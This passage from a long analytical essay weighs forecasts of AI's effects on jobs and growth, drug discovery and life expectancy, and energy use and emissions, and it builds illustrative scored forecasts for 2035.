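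The model leaves out robots, recessions, political reactions and catastrophes. In the model, AI also does little to speed up growth by producing new ideas. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* acknowledges that some of the economists who reviewed the model thought it underestimated this effect. Others questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment.

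### Likely, extreme and best

The median economist considers 2.5% growth most likely. Korinek and colleagues describe their scenarios as "not predictions" and attach no probabilities to them. Their 15% figure only shows what follows from a particular set of assumptions, so it is not Anthropic's forecast and isn't directly comparable with the economists' 2.5%.

Neither figure describes a best case. The extreme scenario has by far the highest growth in the table, but nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The economists' 3.5% is their middle estimate for a world with rapid progress, whether or not governments respond well. *AI 2040* describes a future that its authors consider good, even though only 8% of Americans have jobs in it.

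A best case for work has to specify who benefits. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Clark says that growth as large as in the extreme scenario would give governments options unimaginable today. That is probably true, but the forecast also has to include what governments do with those options.

### A best-case forecast for work in 2035

Here is what such a forecast could look like. It is an illustration, not a prediction.

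> Suppose an expert panel decides that AI reached the survey's rapid scenario by 31 December 2030. Suppose also that by then, federal law entitles workers displaced by automation to 75% of their former salary for 18 months and up to $25,000 a year for two years of retraining. Then each outcome below has the stated probability, and there is a 5% chance that all four happen.

| Measure | Current value | Threshold for 2035 | Source | Comparison forecast | Probability |
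|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median household income, in 2023 dollars | $80,610 (2023) | At least $100,000 | Census Bureau, annual income report | $85,000 | 20% |
| Average working week in private companies | 34.4 hours (November 2026) | At most 32 hours | Bureau of Labor Statistics, employer survey | 34.4 hours | 20% |
| Involuntary unemployment | 4.0% (November 2026) | At most 4.0%, with no rise in hidden unemployment | Bureau of Labor Statistics, household survey | 5.0% | 20% |
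| Labour share | 53% (second quarter of 2026) | At least 53% | Bureau of Labor Statistics, nonfarm businesses | 52% | 15% |

The first published figures for all of 2035 would settle the forecast. If an agency stopped publishing one of them, three labour economists named in advance would choose the closest substitute.

**The condition** uses two policies from the survey, retraining and more generous unemployment insurance. Retraining had the most support among economists, at 72%, and they expected it to raise labor force participation by about a percentage point in the rapid scenario. They expected the unemployment insurance to have no effect on growth or participation, but 62% supported it. Someone who preferred a universal basic income could write a different condition. That policy had the support of 48% of the public and 37% of economists, who expected it to lower participation by two points.

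The income threshold of $100,000 in 2035 is the figure the median economist expects for 2050 if AI advances rapidly. The comparison forecast of $85,000 is a straight-line interpolation between the economists' slow-scenario figures for 2030 and 2050. The same method gives about $90,000 in 2035 for the rapid scenario. The economists' pooled forecasts that far ahead have a standard deviation of roughly $12,000, so $100,000 is about 0.8 standard deviations above the middle. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, the chance of exceeding $100,000 is about 20%. This estimate is rough because the spread comes from the economists' overall forecasts and would be wider if AI advanced rapidly.

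The Census figure is income before tax, so it would not include gains from tax credits. Income after tax would better measure what people can spend, but the survey has no comparison forecast for it.

**Hours.** A 32-hour week is still more than twice as long as the one Keynes imagined. A shorter average week is good news only if people want it, since it can also result from employers cutting shifts. The unemployment threshold therefore includes a check on hidden unemployment, which covers people outside the labour force who say they want a job and people who work part-time because they can't find full-time work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts both groups, and neither group's share of the adult population should be higher than in 2026.

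**Labour share** is the most debatable of the four measures. If most families owned shares in AI companies, workers could receive a smaller part of the economy's output and still be much better off. The measure is useful for people who want ordinary workers to have bargaining power, whatever they receive from investments or the government. An optimist who doesn't care about that could use the share of wealth held by the poorer half of households instead.

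The forecast has to name one series for the labour share because published levels differ so much. Korinek and colleagues start from 60%, Karger and colleagues start from 55.5%, and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives a record low of 53% for the second quarter of 2026. Otherwise, someone could compare two different series and report a fall from 60% to 53% that never happened.

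If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all of them would be

0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.0012

or about 0.1%. The 5% in the forecast assumes that they have causes in common, such as employers competing hard for workers. That assumption could easily be wrong, and the individual forecasts are worth scoring even if the combined one fails.

### What the jobs figures for late 2026 can tell us

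The US economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected it to gain about 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell to 4.0%. Rainey explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) that the workforce had shrunk by about 178,000 people that month and by a million over the year. One economist he quotes called the jobs report "awesomely strong" because most people who want to work already have a job.

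That month's figures already meet the headline part of the illustrative unemployment threshold, even though there was almost no hiring, so the threshold also needs the check on hidden unemployment. Hourly wages rose by 3.0% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, so real wages fell.

November's loss of 6,000 jobs is much too small to be evidence about AI. *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (Brown, 2026) reports that payrolls fell by 156,000 in February and rose by 214,000 in March. The figures also change after publication. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows that the estimated gain for September fell from 60,000 jobs to 3,000. AI isn't the only possible cause of weak hiring either, since CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points out that employers were also dealing with high interest rates and inflation. AI may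 even have added jobs in November, because investment in it helped manufacturing grow.

Participation is a more useful figure because it changes slowly. It was 61.8% in November, down from 62.6% in January 2025. The median economist expected it to reach 61.0% by the start of 2030, so half of the expected fall happened in just over a third of the time, though ageing and lower immigration could explain this without AI. The labour share may also be falling faster than forecast. If the 55.5% in the survey and the 53% that Axios reported come from the same series, the share was already lower in 2026 than economists expected for 2030.

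Comparing workers who are exposed to AI with workers who aren't would give better evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist and co-author of the model, found that unemployment had not worsened for workers in exposed jobs relative to others. Studies of young workers are more mixed. Karger and colleagues cite one in which employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar decline but no strong link to whether companies had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

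None of this can yet distinguish between the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. All three start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026, and they differ very little until after 2027. From then on, the gap in unemployment between cognitive workers and other workers would be worth watching. In normal times, about 2.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed, compared with 5.4% of other workers. By 2030, that gap hardly changes in the modest scenario and almost disappears in the substantial one. In the extreme scenario it reverses, and cognitive workers are far more likely than others to be out of work.

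## Health: drugs, death rates and length of life

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. Two drugs approved in 2014 slow the damage, but nothing reverses it. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI both to choose the protein that rentosertib blocks and to design the molecule, so the drug is one of the best tests so far of what AI can do for medicine.

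### Rentosertib from computer to clinic

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico chose TNIK as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). The company's software combined measurements of patients' lung tissue with text from papers, clinical trials and grant applications, and ranked possible targets. The team limited the search to kinases (enzymes that switch other proteins on and off) and filtered for novel targets that a small molecule could block. TNIK ranked first. Cancer researchers already knew about it, but nobody had studied it as a target for IPF.

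A second program then generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK's known structure, and chemists made and tested the promising ones. The first candidates to block TNIK dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too fast, so the team kept improving them until it had rentosertib. This took about 18 months from choosing the target, while *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives three to five years as typical.

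After a safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Insilico ran a Phase 2a trial at 22 sites in China. It randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. *AI Meets IPF*, the company's account of the trial, reports the change in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by 98.4 mL in the 18 patients on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 mL in the 17 on placebo (95% confidence interval −116.1 to 75.6).

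The drug's estimated effect is the difference between the groups, 118.7 mL, and combining the two intervals gives a range of roughly −10 to 250 mL. The trial therefore can't rule out that the drug does nothing for lung function, even though the 98 mL gain among treated patients is more than the roughly 80 mL that doctors consider meaningful to a patient. The result also comes from the best of three doses, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity and diarrhoea among the drug's side effects.

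In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. The trial will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks. The company expects first results in December 2029 and approval in September 2030, according to *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026).

Insilico identified TNIK at the end of 2019, so even on the company's own schedule the drug will take almost 11 years, about nine of them after the AI work was done. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told reporters that after the discovery stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Even if AI had found the molecule in an afternoon, patients would get it in 2029 instead of 2030.

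### What usually happens to a drug in trials

| Stage | Purpose | Usual length | Usual success rate | AI-discovered drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose, in tens of people | 2.3 years | 52% | 75–90% |
| Phase 2 | First evidence that it works, in up to a few hundred patients | 3.6 years | 29% | About 40% |
| Phase 3 | Proof that it works, in hundreds or thousands of patients | 3.3 years | 54%, including review | Too few to say |
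| Review | The regulator's decision | 1.3 years | | Too few to say |

"Success" here means moving on to the next stage. The lengths are averages that BIO, an American trade association, published for 2011–2020. The usual success rates for the first two phases come from *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization*, which also gives an overall rate of 8.1%. Dividing gives the rate for the last two stages:

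0.081 / (0.52 × 0.289) ≈ 0.54

The high Phase 1 success rate for AI-discovered drugs comes mainly from a 2024 analysis, described in *Redefining drug discovery*, in which 21 of 24 molecules succeeded. With so few molecules, the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 97%. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a Phase 1 success rate of 75% for AI-enabled drugs at small companies over the latest three years. In Phase 2, these drugs did about as well as other drugs at small companies.

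*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a sensible explanation. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule behaves safely and predictably in the body, and AI is good at designing such molecules. Phase 2 tests whether blocking the target helps patients, which depends on biology that AI doesn't yet predict much better than people do. But the Phase 1 advantage may not come from AI's designs. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the objection that most of these programmes work on familiar targets and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

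If the advantage is real and nothing else changes, raising Phase 1 success from 52% to between 75% and 87.5% would lift the overall success rate from 8% to between 12% and 14%. That would help patients a great deal, but about six in seven drugs would still fail. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, mentions that a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, which Verge Genomics identified with AI, never got past an early trial.

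### The first approval, under four definitions

By one definition, a regulator first approved a drug discovered with AI years ago. In early 2020, researchers used AI to search a large map of medical knowledge for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19, and picked the arthritis drug baricitinib. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave it full approval for hospitalised COVID patients in May 2022, according to the University of Virginia School of Medicine's *US FDA Approves Baricitinib* (2022).

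A slightly stricter definition requires software to have helped design the molecule. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, could meet it within months. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA is due to decide on the drug in mid-March 2027. The pill came from Nimbus, which describes its methods in LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026) as ranging from physics-based molecular design to machine learning. Whether physics simulations count as AI is a judgment call, and a forecaster who hasn't made it before the FDA decides may be tempted to choose the answer that makes the forecast correct.

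If the molecule has to come from a generative model, the leading candidate is GB-0895, an asthma antibody. Generate:Biomedicines (2025) used such a model to make it bind more tightly and last longer, but the target was already well known. Its first Phase 3 trial was recruiting by March 2026, according to CenterWatch's *A Study to Investigate GB-0895 Adjunctive Therapy in Adults and Adolescents*. In a headline, Insilico calls its own trial the world's first Phase 3 trial of a "generative AI-driven" drug, which is true only if that term requires AI to have chosen the target too.

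The success rates give a starting point for a forecast with a deadline of 31 December 2031.

Rentosertib has completed only a small, short Phase 2a trial, so it still carries much of the risk that a larger Phase 2 trial would have removed. Its chance of approval is therefore estimated as the midpoint between the usual chances for drugs entering Phase 2 and Phase 3. A drug entering Phase 3 usually has a 54% chance of approval. A drug entering Phase 2 has a 28.9% chance of reaching Phase 3, and so a 0.289 × 0.54 ≈ 16% chance of approval. The midpoint is 35%. The company's schedule leaves 15 months to spare before the deadline, but trials often recruit slowly. Assuming a 75% chance that an approval would come in time, the chance of approval by the deadline is 0.35 × 0.75, or about 26%.

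**GB-0895.** It skipped Phase 2 altogether, but another antibody against the same target is already on the market, so 54% seems fair. It started earlier, so suppose an 85% chance of making the deadline, which gives 0.54 × 0.85 ≈ 46%. If the two drugs succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one approval is

1 − (1 − 0.26) × (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.60

| What counts as discovered with AI | Leading drug | Chance of approval by the end of 2031 |
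|---|---|---|
| AI found a new use for an existing drug | Baricitinib | Happened in 2022 |
| Software helped design the molecule | Zasocitinib | About 95% |
| A generative model designed or improved the molecule | GB-0895 | About 60% |
| AI chose the target and designed the molecule | Rentosertib | About 26% |

The third row assumes that rentosertib would count too, and the second that about nine in ten drugs under review win approval. Other drugs add little before 2032, because one that starts Phase 2 now will typically need another eight years. A version that others could score might read:

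> There is a 60% chance that by 31 December 2031 the FDA, the European Commission or China's drug regulator will approve a new molecule that a generative AI model designed or improved. A paper or patent from before the Phase 3 results must describe the model's role. New uses of drugs already on sale do not count.

The forecast lists several regulators because Insilico ran rentosertib's Phase 2a trial in China, so approval could come there first. Approval in China would not make the drug available to Americans. Any first approval would be a minor advance for health, since companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025 and one more would raise that number by about 1%.

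### Measuring the end of disease

Demis Hassabis has claimed that the end of disease could be within reach in a decade. Checking this requires a measure that covers all diseases. One option is the number of diseases with an approved treatment, which has plenty of room to rise because only about 5% of the roughly 7,000 known rare diseases have one. But that number can rise without people becoming healthier. Tuberculosis, for example, has been curable with cheap drugs for decades and still kills more than a million people a year.

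A better measure is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which equals one year of healthy life lost. Living for ten years with a condition that researchers weight at 0.2 counts as two DALYs, and dying 30 years early counts as about 30. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle, estimates the total for almost every disease and country. After adjustment for ageing populations, the rate per person fell by about an eighth between 2010 and 2023, or 1% a year.

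"Ending most disease" should mean at least halving that rate. On the existing trend the rate would fall by about 10% in a decade, so Hassabis's claim, read this way, requires progress about seven times as fast. It also requires AI to help deliver treatments as well as discover them. If Hassabis meant only what science will make possible, and not what reaches clinics in poor countries, his claim is reasonable, but he would need to forecast the number of treatable diseases and stop calling it the end of disease.

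### Why a cure for cancer would add about three years

Amodei's forecast that the human lifespan could double to 150 sounds like a forecast about life expectancy, which is a poor early sign of medical progress. In 1990 the demographers Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel calculated that eliminating every cancer death in the United States would raise life expectancy at birth by just over three years.

Curing cancer would add about three years to the average American's life if the one person in five who now dies of it gained about 15 years. The gain isn't larger because most people who die of cancer are old, and someone who survives it at 75 still faces heart disease, stroke and dementia.

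The same answer follows roughly from how death rates rise with age. An adult's risk of dying in a given year doubles about every eight years. Removing a share *s* of the risk at every age therefore makes people as safe as they used to be at a younger age, and the number of years gained is about

8 × log₂(1 / (1 − *s*))

With *s* = 0.2 this gives 2.6 years. The published figure is a little higher because cancer causes a larger share of deaths in late middle age than among the very old.

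If each halving of death rates adds about 8 years, raising life expectancy from today's 79 years to 150 would take 71 / 8 ≈ 9 halvings, so death rates at every age would have to fall by a factor of about 470. An 80-year-old American, who now has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, would need a risk as low as a ten-year-old's today. Curing diseases one at a time is very unlikely to achieve that, but slowing ageing itself might. If the risk of death doubled every 16 years from the age of 30 onwards, people would not reach the risk that 80-year-olds face today until they were 130.

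Some companies hope to do this. Zhavoronkov told reporters that the protein TNIK "looks like a longevity target to us", but that proving it would take many more experiments. So far, this hope is based on a 12-week trial in people with one lung disease.

A good measure for Amodei's claim would be the chance that an 80-year-old dies within a year. Statistics offices publish this figure regularly, so progress could be checked long before anyone reaches 150. Halving that risk, along with the risk at other ages, would add eight years of life, which would already be extraordinary.

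### Which figures would move first

Life expectancy can hide progress against a particular disease, because it also responds to things that have nothing to do with new medicines. Between 2013 and 2023, the age-adjusted American cancer death rate fell by 13%, but life expectancy fell from 78.8 years to 78.4, largely because of drug overdoses and COVID.

Death rates from specific causes can change much faster than life expectancy. When combination therapy for HIV arrived in the United States, the age-adjusted death rate from HIV fell by 47% between 1996 and 1997. HIV accounted for just over 1% of deaths, so the drop barely changed life expectancy. If AI produces a cure for a disease, the death rate from that disease should fall measurably within a few years of the cure's approval.

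Annual drug approvals are a slow measure of AI's effect on drug discovery. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a median of 8.3 years in clinical development, so even if AI doubled the number of good candidates in 2028, approvals would hardly change before 2036 unless trials also became shorter.

Trial duration is therefore worth watching now, and it has been increasing. Roland reports that development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade because trials took longer, partly due to slow enrolment, and because companies waited longer between trials. AI could help with both. The other early sign is the Phase 2 success rate. If AI-discovered drugs began to succeed in 60% of Phase 2 trials instead of 40%, that would be the first good evidence that AI improves our understanding of disease, and it would appear years before any fall in deaths.

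### Radiologists after Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years, but added that it might take ten.

The part of Hinton's forecast about capability largely came true for specific tasks. In 2017 a Stanford team reported that its model detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the radiologists it was compared with. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which enrolled more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Reading every kind of scan as well as a specialist is harder, so a strict scorer might still mark Hinton down.

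The part about jobs was wrong. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and radiologists were among the country's best-paid doctors. Reading images takes up only about a third of their time. They also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures. Most approved AI tools look for one or a few findings, and hospitals still want a doctor to take responsibility for the report. Faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans.

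Hinton later said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He could have avoided the problem by forecasting separately how well models would read scans and how many radiologists would have work if the models read them well. Someone who gave the first forecast a 90% probability and the second its own probability would have a respectable record today.

The number of radiologists is the wrong measure of AI's benefit to health, because a country could employ twice as many and still benefit greatly from AI if they missed fewer tumours. The Swedish result is closer to what matters, and the share of cancers that doctors find only at a late stage would be closer still.

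### A best-case forecast for health in 2035

The forecast below is illustrative. Its condition concerns research and regulation, because rentosertib's schedule suggests that better research alone would change little by 2035.

> Each outcome below has the stated probability if two conditions are met by 31 December 2029. First, a panel of biologists, named in advance, decides that AI can plan and direct research as well as leading human teams. Second, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency let companies start Phase 3 trials based on interim Phase 2 results, and decide on nine in ten applications within six months.

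| Measure | Latest value | Threshold for 2035 | Comparison forecast | Source | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs launched worldwide | 79 (2025) | At least 120 | 80 | IQVIA Institute, annual report | 15% |
| Median time in clinical trials for drugs approved that year | 8.3 years | At most 6.5 years | 8.3 years | FDA approvals and trial registries | 15% |
| US cancer deaths per 100,000 people, adjusted for age | 141.8 (2023) | At most 100 | 120 | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | 10% |
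| DALYs per person worldwide, adjusted for age, without injuries | 100 (2023 level) | At most 75 | 88 | IHME | 10% |
| US life expectancy at birth | 79.0 years (2024) | At least 82 years | 80.3 years | CDC | 15% |

The first figures that each source publishes for 2035 determine whether the forecast was right. But IHME revises its whole series with every edition, so its 2023 and 2035 values must come from the same edition.

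**New drugs.** If every company matched the 75% Phase 1 success rate that IQVIA found for AI-enabled drugs, and nothing else changed, launches would rise from 79 to about 114 a year (79 × 75/52). Reaching 120 would take a slightly larger improvement, and it would have to come from drugs that are mostly already in trials or about to enter them.

**Cancer.** The comparison forecast assumes the cancer death rate keeps falling by 1.4% a year, as it did between 2013 and 2023. Using the 2% that Amodei cites would give a rate of 111 instead of 120. If the old trend continues until the condition is met at the end of 2029, the rate will be about 130, and reaching 100 would take a fall of more than 4% a year for six years. Deaths from lung cancer have fallen that fast, but deaths from all cancers combined never have. Amodei's 95% reduction would mean a rate of about 7, far below even this best case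 of 100.

**Life expectancy.** American death rates fell by about 1% a year between 2000 and 2019. By the formula above, continuing at that pace would add 0.116 years to life expectancy each year, or 1.3 years by 2035. Raising life expectancy to 82 would take a 23% fall in death rates at every age. As a precedent, Americans gained 3.7 years between 1968 and 1979, when deaths from heart disease dropped sharply. A rise to 82 could also come from weight-loss drugs or fewer overdoses, with AI contributing very little.

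**The global burden of disease** has a low probability, 10%, because much of that burden falls on countries where neither of the two regulators named in the condition has authority. It is also the only row where delivering old medicines cheaply matters as much as discovering new ones. An optimist who cares most about the world's poorest people could reasonably add a condition about health funding and raise the probability.

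## Energy: electricity, emissions and the speed of building

The data centres that run AI add to electricity demand. AI could also cut emissions by helping people use energy more efficiently or build clean power faster. Utilities meter the electricity that data centres use, but measuring the emissions cuts requires an estimate of what emissions would have been without AI.

### What data centres use

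The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published the most widely used projections of data centres' electricity use. *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected 945 TWh in 2030 and about 1,200 TWh in 2035. A year later, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, also from the IEA, put use in 2025 at 485 TWh and raised the 2030 projection by only 5 TWh, to 950 TWh. AI-focused data centres should account for 465 TWh of the 2030 figure, about half, according to the trade publication Enlit.

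The projections for 2035 range from 700 to 1,700 TWh. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year, but generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Nobody knows whether these efficiency gains or the growth of more demanding uses will have the larger effect on electricity demand.

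In 2025 the IEA estimated that electricity for data centres caused about 180 million tonnes of CO2 a year. It expected 300 million tonnes in 2035, or 500 million if AI spread especially fast. The 2026 update raised the 300 million forecast to about 350 million, which is only about 2% of emissions from electricity.

### Two estimates of the savings

The IEA also estimated what would happen if industry, transport and buildings widely adopted existing AI tools. Better control of heating and cooling, for example, can save about 10% of a building's energy, and better routes and driving can save 5–10% of a vehicle's. The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that these tools would avoid a total of 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2035, without counting any breakthroughs. That is four times the updated figure for data centres, so a quarter of the savings would be enough to offset their emissions.

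Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, reached a much higher figure. They estimated that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year by 2035, a unit that also covers other greenhouse gases such as methane. Nicholas Stern is an economist best known for his 2006 review of the costs of climate change. For products that people have to choose, such as electric cars and meat substitutes, the method works like this:

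1. Rate the product on affordability, attractiveness and accessibility, each on a five-colour scale from dark red to dark green. This gives 5^3 = 125 possible combinations.
2. Turn the ratings into a score, and read the product's market share off an S-shaped curve based on how similar technologies spread in the past.
3. Do this for 2035 with and without AI. The difference in market share is AI's effect.

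They expect meat and dairy substitutes to have 8–14% of their market in 2035 without AI. If AI finds proteins with better taste and texture, the share rises to 18–33%, and if it also makes them as cheap as the real thing, to 27–50%. That would save between 0.9 and 3.0 billion tonnes. Better use of solar and wind power saves another 1.8 billion, and shared cars and cheaper batteries save 0.5 to 0.6 billion. The ends of the range are therefore

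1.8 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 3.2 and 1.8 + 3.0 + 0.6 = 5.4

Meat and dairy account for 2.1 billion of the 2.2 billion tonnes between the low and high estimates, so the range mostly reflects how good and how cheap meat substitutes might become. The estimate for electricity has no range, although it rests on the bold assumption that AI can raise the output of solar and wind farms by up to 20%. Stern and colleagues also mention a DeepMind result that raised the *value* of wind power by 20%, but it did so through better wind predictions, which don't increase output.

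| | IEA | Stern and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Savings in 2035 | 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 | 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent |
| Where | Industry, transport, buildings | Electricity, meat and dairy, cars |
| What AI does | Existing tools spread widely | Also discovers better proteins and batteries |
| Emissions from data centres in 2035 | 0.3–0.5 billion tonnes | 0.4–1.6 billion tonnes |
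| Rebound effects | Not deducted | Not deducted |
| Probability | None | None |

The two estimates overlap only in transport, so comparing them does little to verify either. Other researchers can't easily check the higher estimate, because the underlying data are confidential and held by Systemiq, the consultancy where several of the co-authors work.

A rebound effect occurs when savings lead people to use more. The IEA's example is self-driving cars, which could be efficient and still raise energy use by drawing people away from buses and trains. Economic growth could have a similar effect on a larger scale. In its 2026 update, the IEA estimated that AI could save 3% of the world's final energy use by 2035, but that growth caused by AI could raise energy demand by 1–4%. The two effects could roughly cancel out.

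### Real demand and speculative savings

Critics object that AI is already adding to electricity demand, while most of the savings are still only promised. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, a study for campaign groups, Joshi (2026) collected 154 claims about AI's climate benefits from eight sources, including the IEA, Stern and colleagues, Google and Microsoft. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic papers, and 36% cited nothing. Joshi traced the IEA's claim that AI tools can avoid up to half of wasted building materials to the website of a company that estimates construction costs, which offered no evidence.

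A real benefit can be overstated, as in Google's claims about solar power. Google associated its rooftop-mapping tool with 6 million tonnes of avoided emissions in 2024. Joshi points out that this figure includes the savings from all the solar panels installed with the tool's help, even those that people would have installed anyway. Google needed to compare it with a forecast of how many panels people would have installed without the tool.

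Joshi also found that 97% of the claims concerned "traditional" AI, meaning older or narrower kinds such as programs that predict wind speeds, and not general chatbots. He concludes that we could have most of the benefits without most of the new data centres. That seems right for heating controls and wind forecasts, but it is less clear for scientific discovery, where general models are increasingly useful. His "traditional" category also includes some language models with a narrow purpose. His audit shows that many of the examples are poorly supported, but it doesn't test the totals of 1.4 and 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes, because he left out the modelling behind them.

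*Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) argues that fossil fuels will meet most of the new demand, and that there is little reason to think AGI will arrive in time to prevent a climate catastrophe. The IEA instead expects renewables to meet half of the growth in data-centre demand. The paper's point about timing is stronger, because CO2 released in 2027 will still be warming the planet in 2035. But the IEA's savings could come without AGI if building owners, factories and hauliers adopted tools they can buy today.

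The IEA says there is "currently no momentum" that would ensure widespread adoption, and that the effect could be marginal even in 2035. It names missing data, skills and digital equipment among the obstacles. The 1.4 billion tonnes therefore depends on widespread adoption, to which the IEA assigns no probability. Critics are right to call the figure speculative, though that doesn't mean it is false.

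### Working out how hard something is to build

Neither estimate covers what might happen if AI could do nearly all the work of designing and building an energy system. Some researchers expect enormous changes within a few years of that point. Ajeya Cotra, for example, thinks a civilisation of superhuman AI agents would likely develop spacecraft that travel near the speed of light, or machines that build with individual molecules, after a year or two.

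Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that such claims depend on how hard the technology is to build as well as on how capable AI becomes, and that very few people have studied the first question. It proposes a procedure for doing so:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward.
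2. State assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long those workers would need, or what resources they would use.

The idea comes from exploratory engineering, in which people use known physics to work out whether a machine that nobody can build yet is possible. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. His equation relates a rocket's final speed to the speed of its exhaust:

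final speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel / mass without fuel)

A rocket needs a speed of about 11.2 km/s to escape the Earth's gravity. Burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 km/s, so, ignoring air resistance, the fuelled rocket has to weigh e^(11.2/4.5) ≈ 12 times as much as the empty one. Gunpowder's exhaust speed is roughly 1 km/s, so a gunpowder rocket would have to weigh about 73,000 times as much fuelled as empty. Tsiolkovsky could therefore rule out gunpowder and recommend liquid fuel without building anything.

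Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for communication satellites was about 19 years early. A satellite about 36,000 km above the equator takes a day to circle the Earth, so it stays over the same spot, and three of them can relay signals almost everywhere. Clarke was right about the orbit, but he imagined the satellites as crewed space stations.

Epoch AI answers three objections to its proposal. One is that others have already done this work. Epoch AI replies that earlier work mostly estimated AI's effect on GDP, which is little help in predicting when a particular technology will arrive, or used analogies with fast-breeding animals like fruit flies. Stuart Armstrong, who organised the grading of Kurzweil's predictions, and Anders Sandberg came closer. They started from a 1980s design for a self-copying probe and argued that humanity could launch a project to colonise the reachable universe within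 decades, but they made no explicit assumptions about AI.

Others object that the future is too uncertain for this kind of exercise. Epoch AI cites Tsiolkovsky and Clarke as counterexamples, and admits that it chose them because they succeeded. It also argues that showing a path exists is easier than predicting when someone will follow it. That's true, but it limits how the answer can be used. For example, nobody could have predicted from Tsiolkovsky's equation that the first rocket to reach space would be a German weapon in 1944.

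The third objection, that nobody can model a superintelligence, has a convincing reply. If a billion AI workers as good as human experts could build something in three years, a billion smarter ones could build it at least as fast. If the expert-level workers couldn't, modeling them would still show which further abilities are needed.

Under the seven-part test, the procedure supplies a measure, a condition and a rough length of time. The forecaster still has to add a probability and a start date.

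### Solar power that copies itself

Epoch AI could think of only one public example of the approach, the work of Damon Binder, a physicist at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder (2026) asks how fast an energy system could grow if robots did all the work. He begins with the *energy payback time*, the time a system takes to produce as much energy as went into making it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day has an energy payback time of ten days.

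Binder's panel is a plastic film, more like the sheeting farmers spread over fields than a glass panel. Robots unroll it and staple it to the ground. Each square metre weighs about 100 grams and delivers an average of 40 watts. The full design adds batteries for the night, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron, and a 1,000 km power line. For each watt delivered, the energy needed to make everything is

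0.154 MJ (panels) + 0.572 MJ (cables, converters and power line) + 0.174 MJ (batteries) = 0.90 MJ

One watt supplies 0.0864 MJ a day, so the payback time is 0.90 / 0.0864 ≈ 10.4 days. If the system uses all its output to copy itself, it grows by 1/10.4 ≈ 9.6% a day, compounded continuously, and doubles in ln 2 × 10.4 ≈ 7.2 days.

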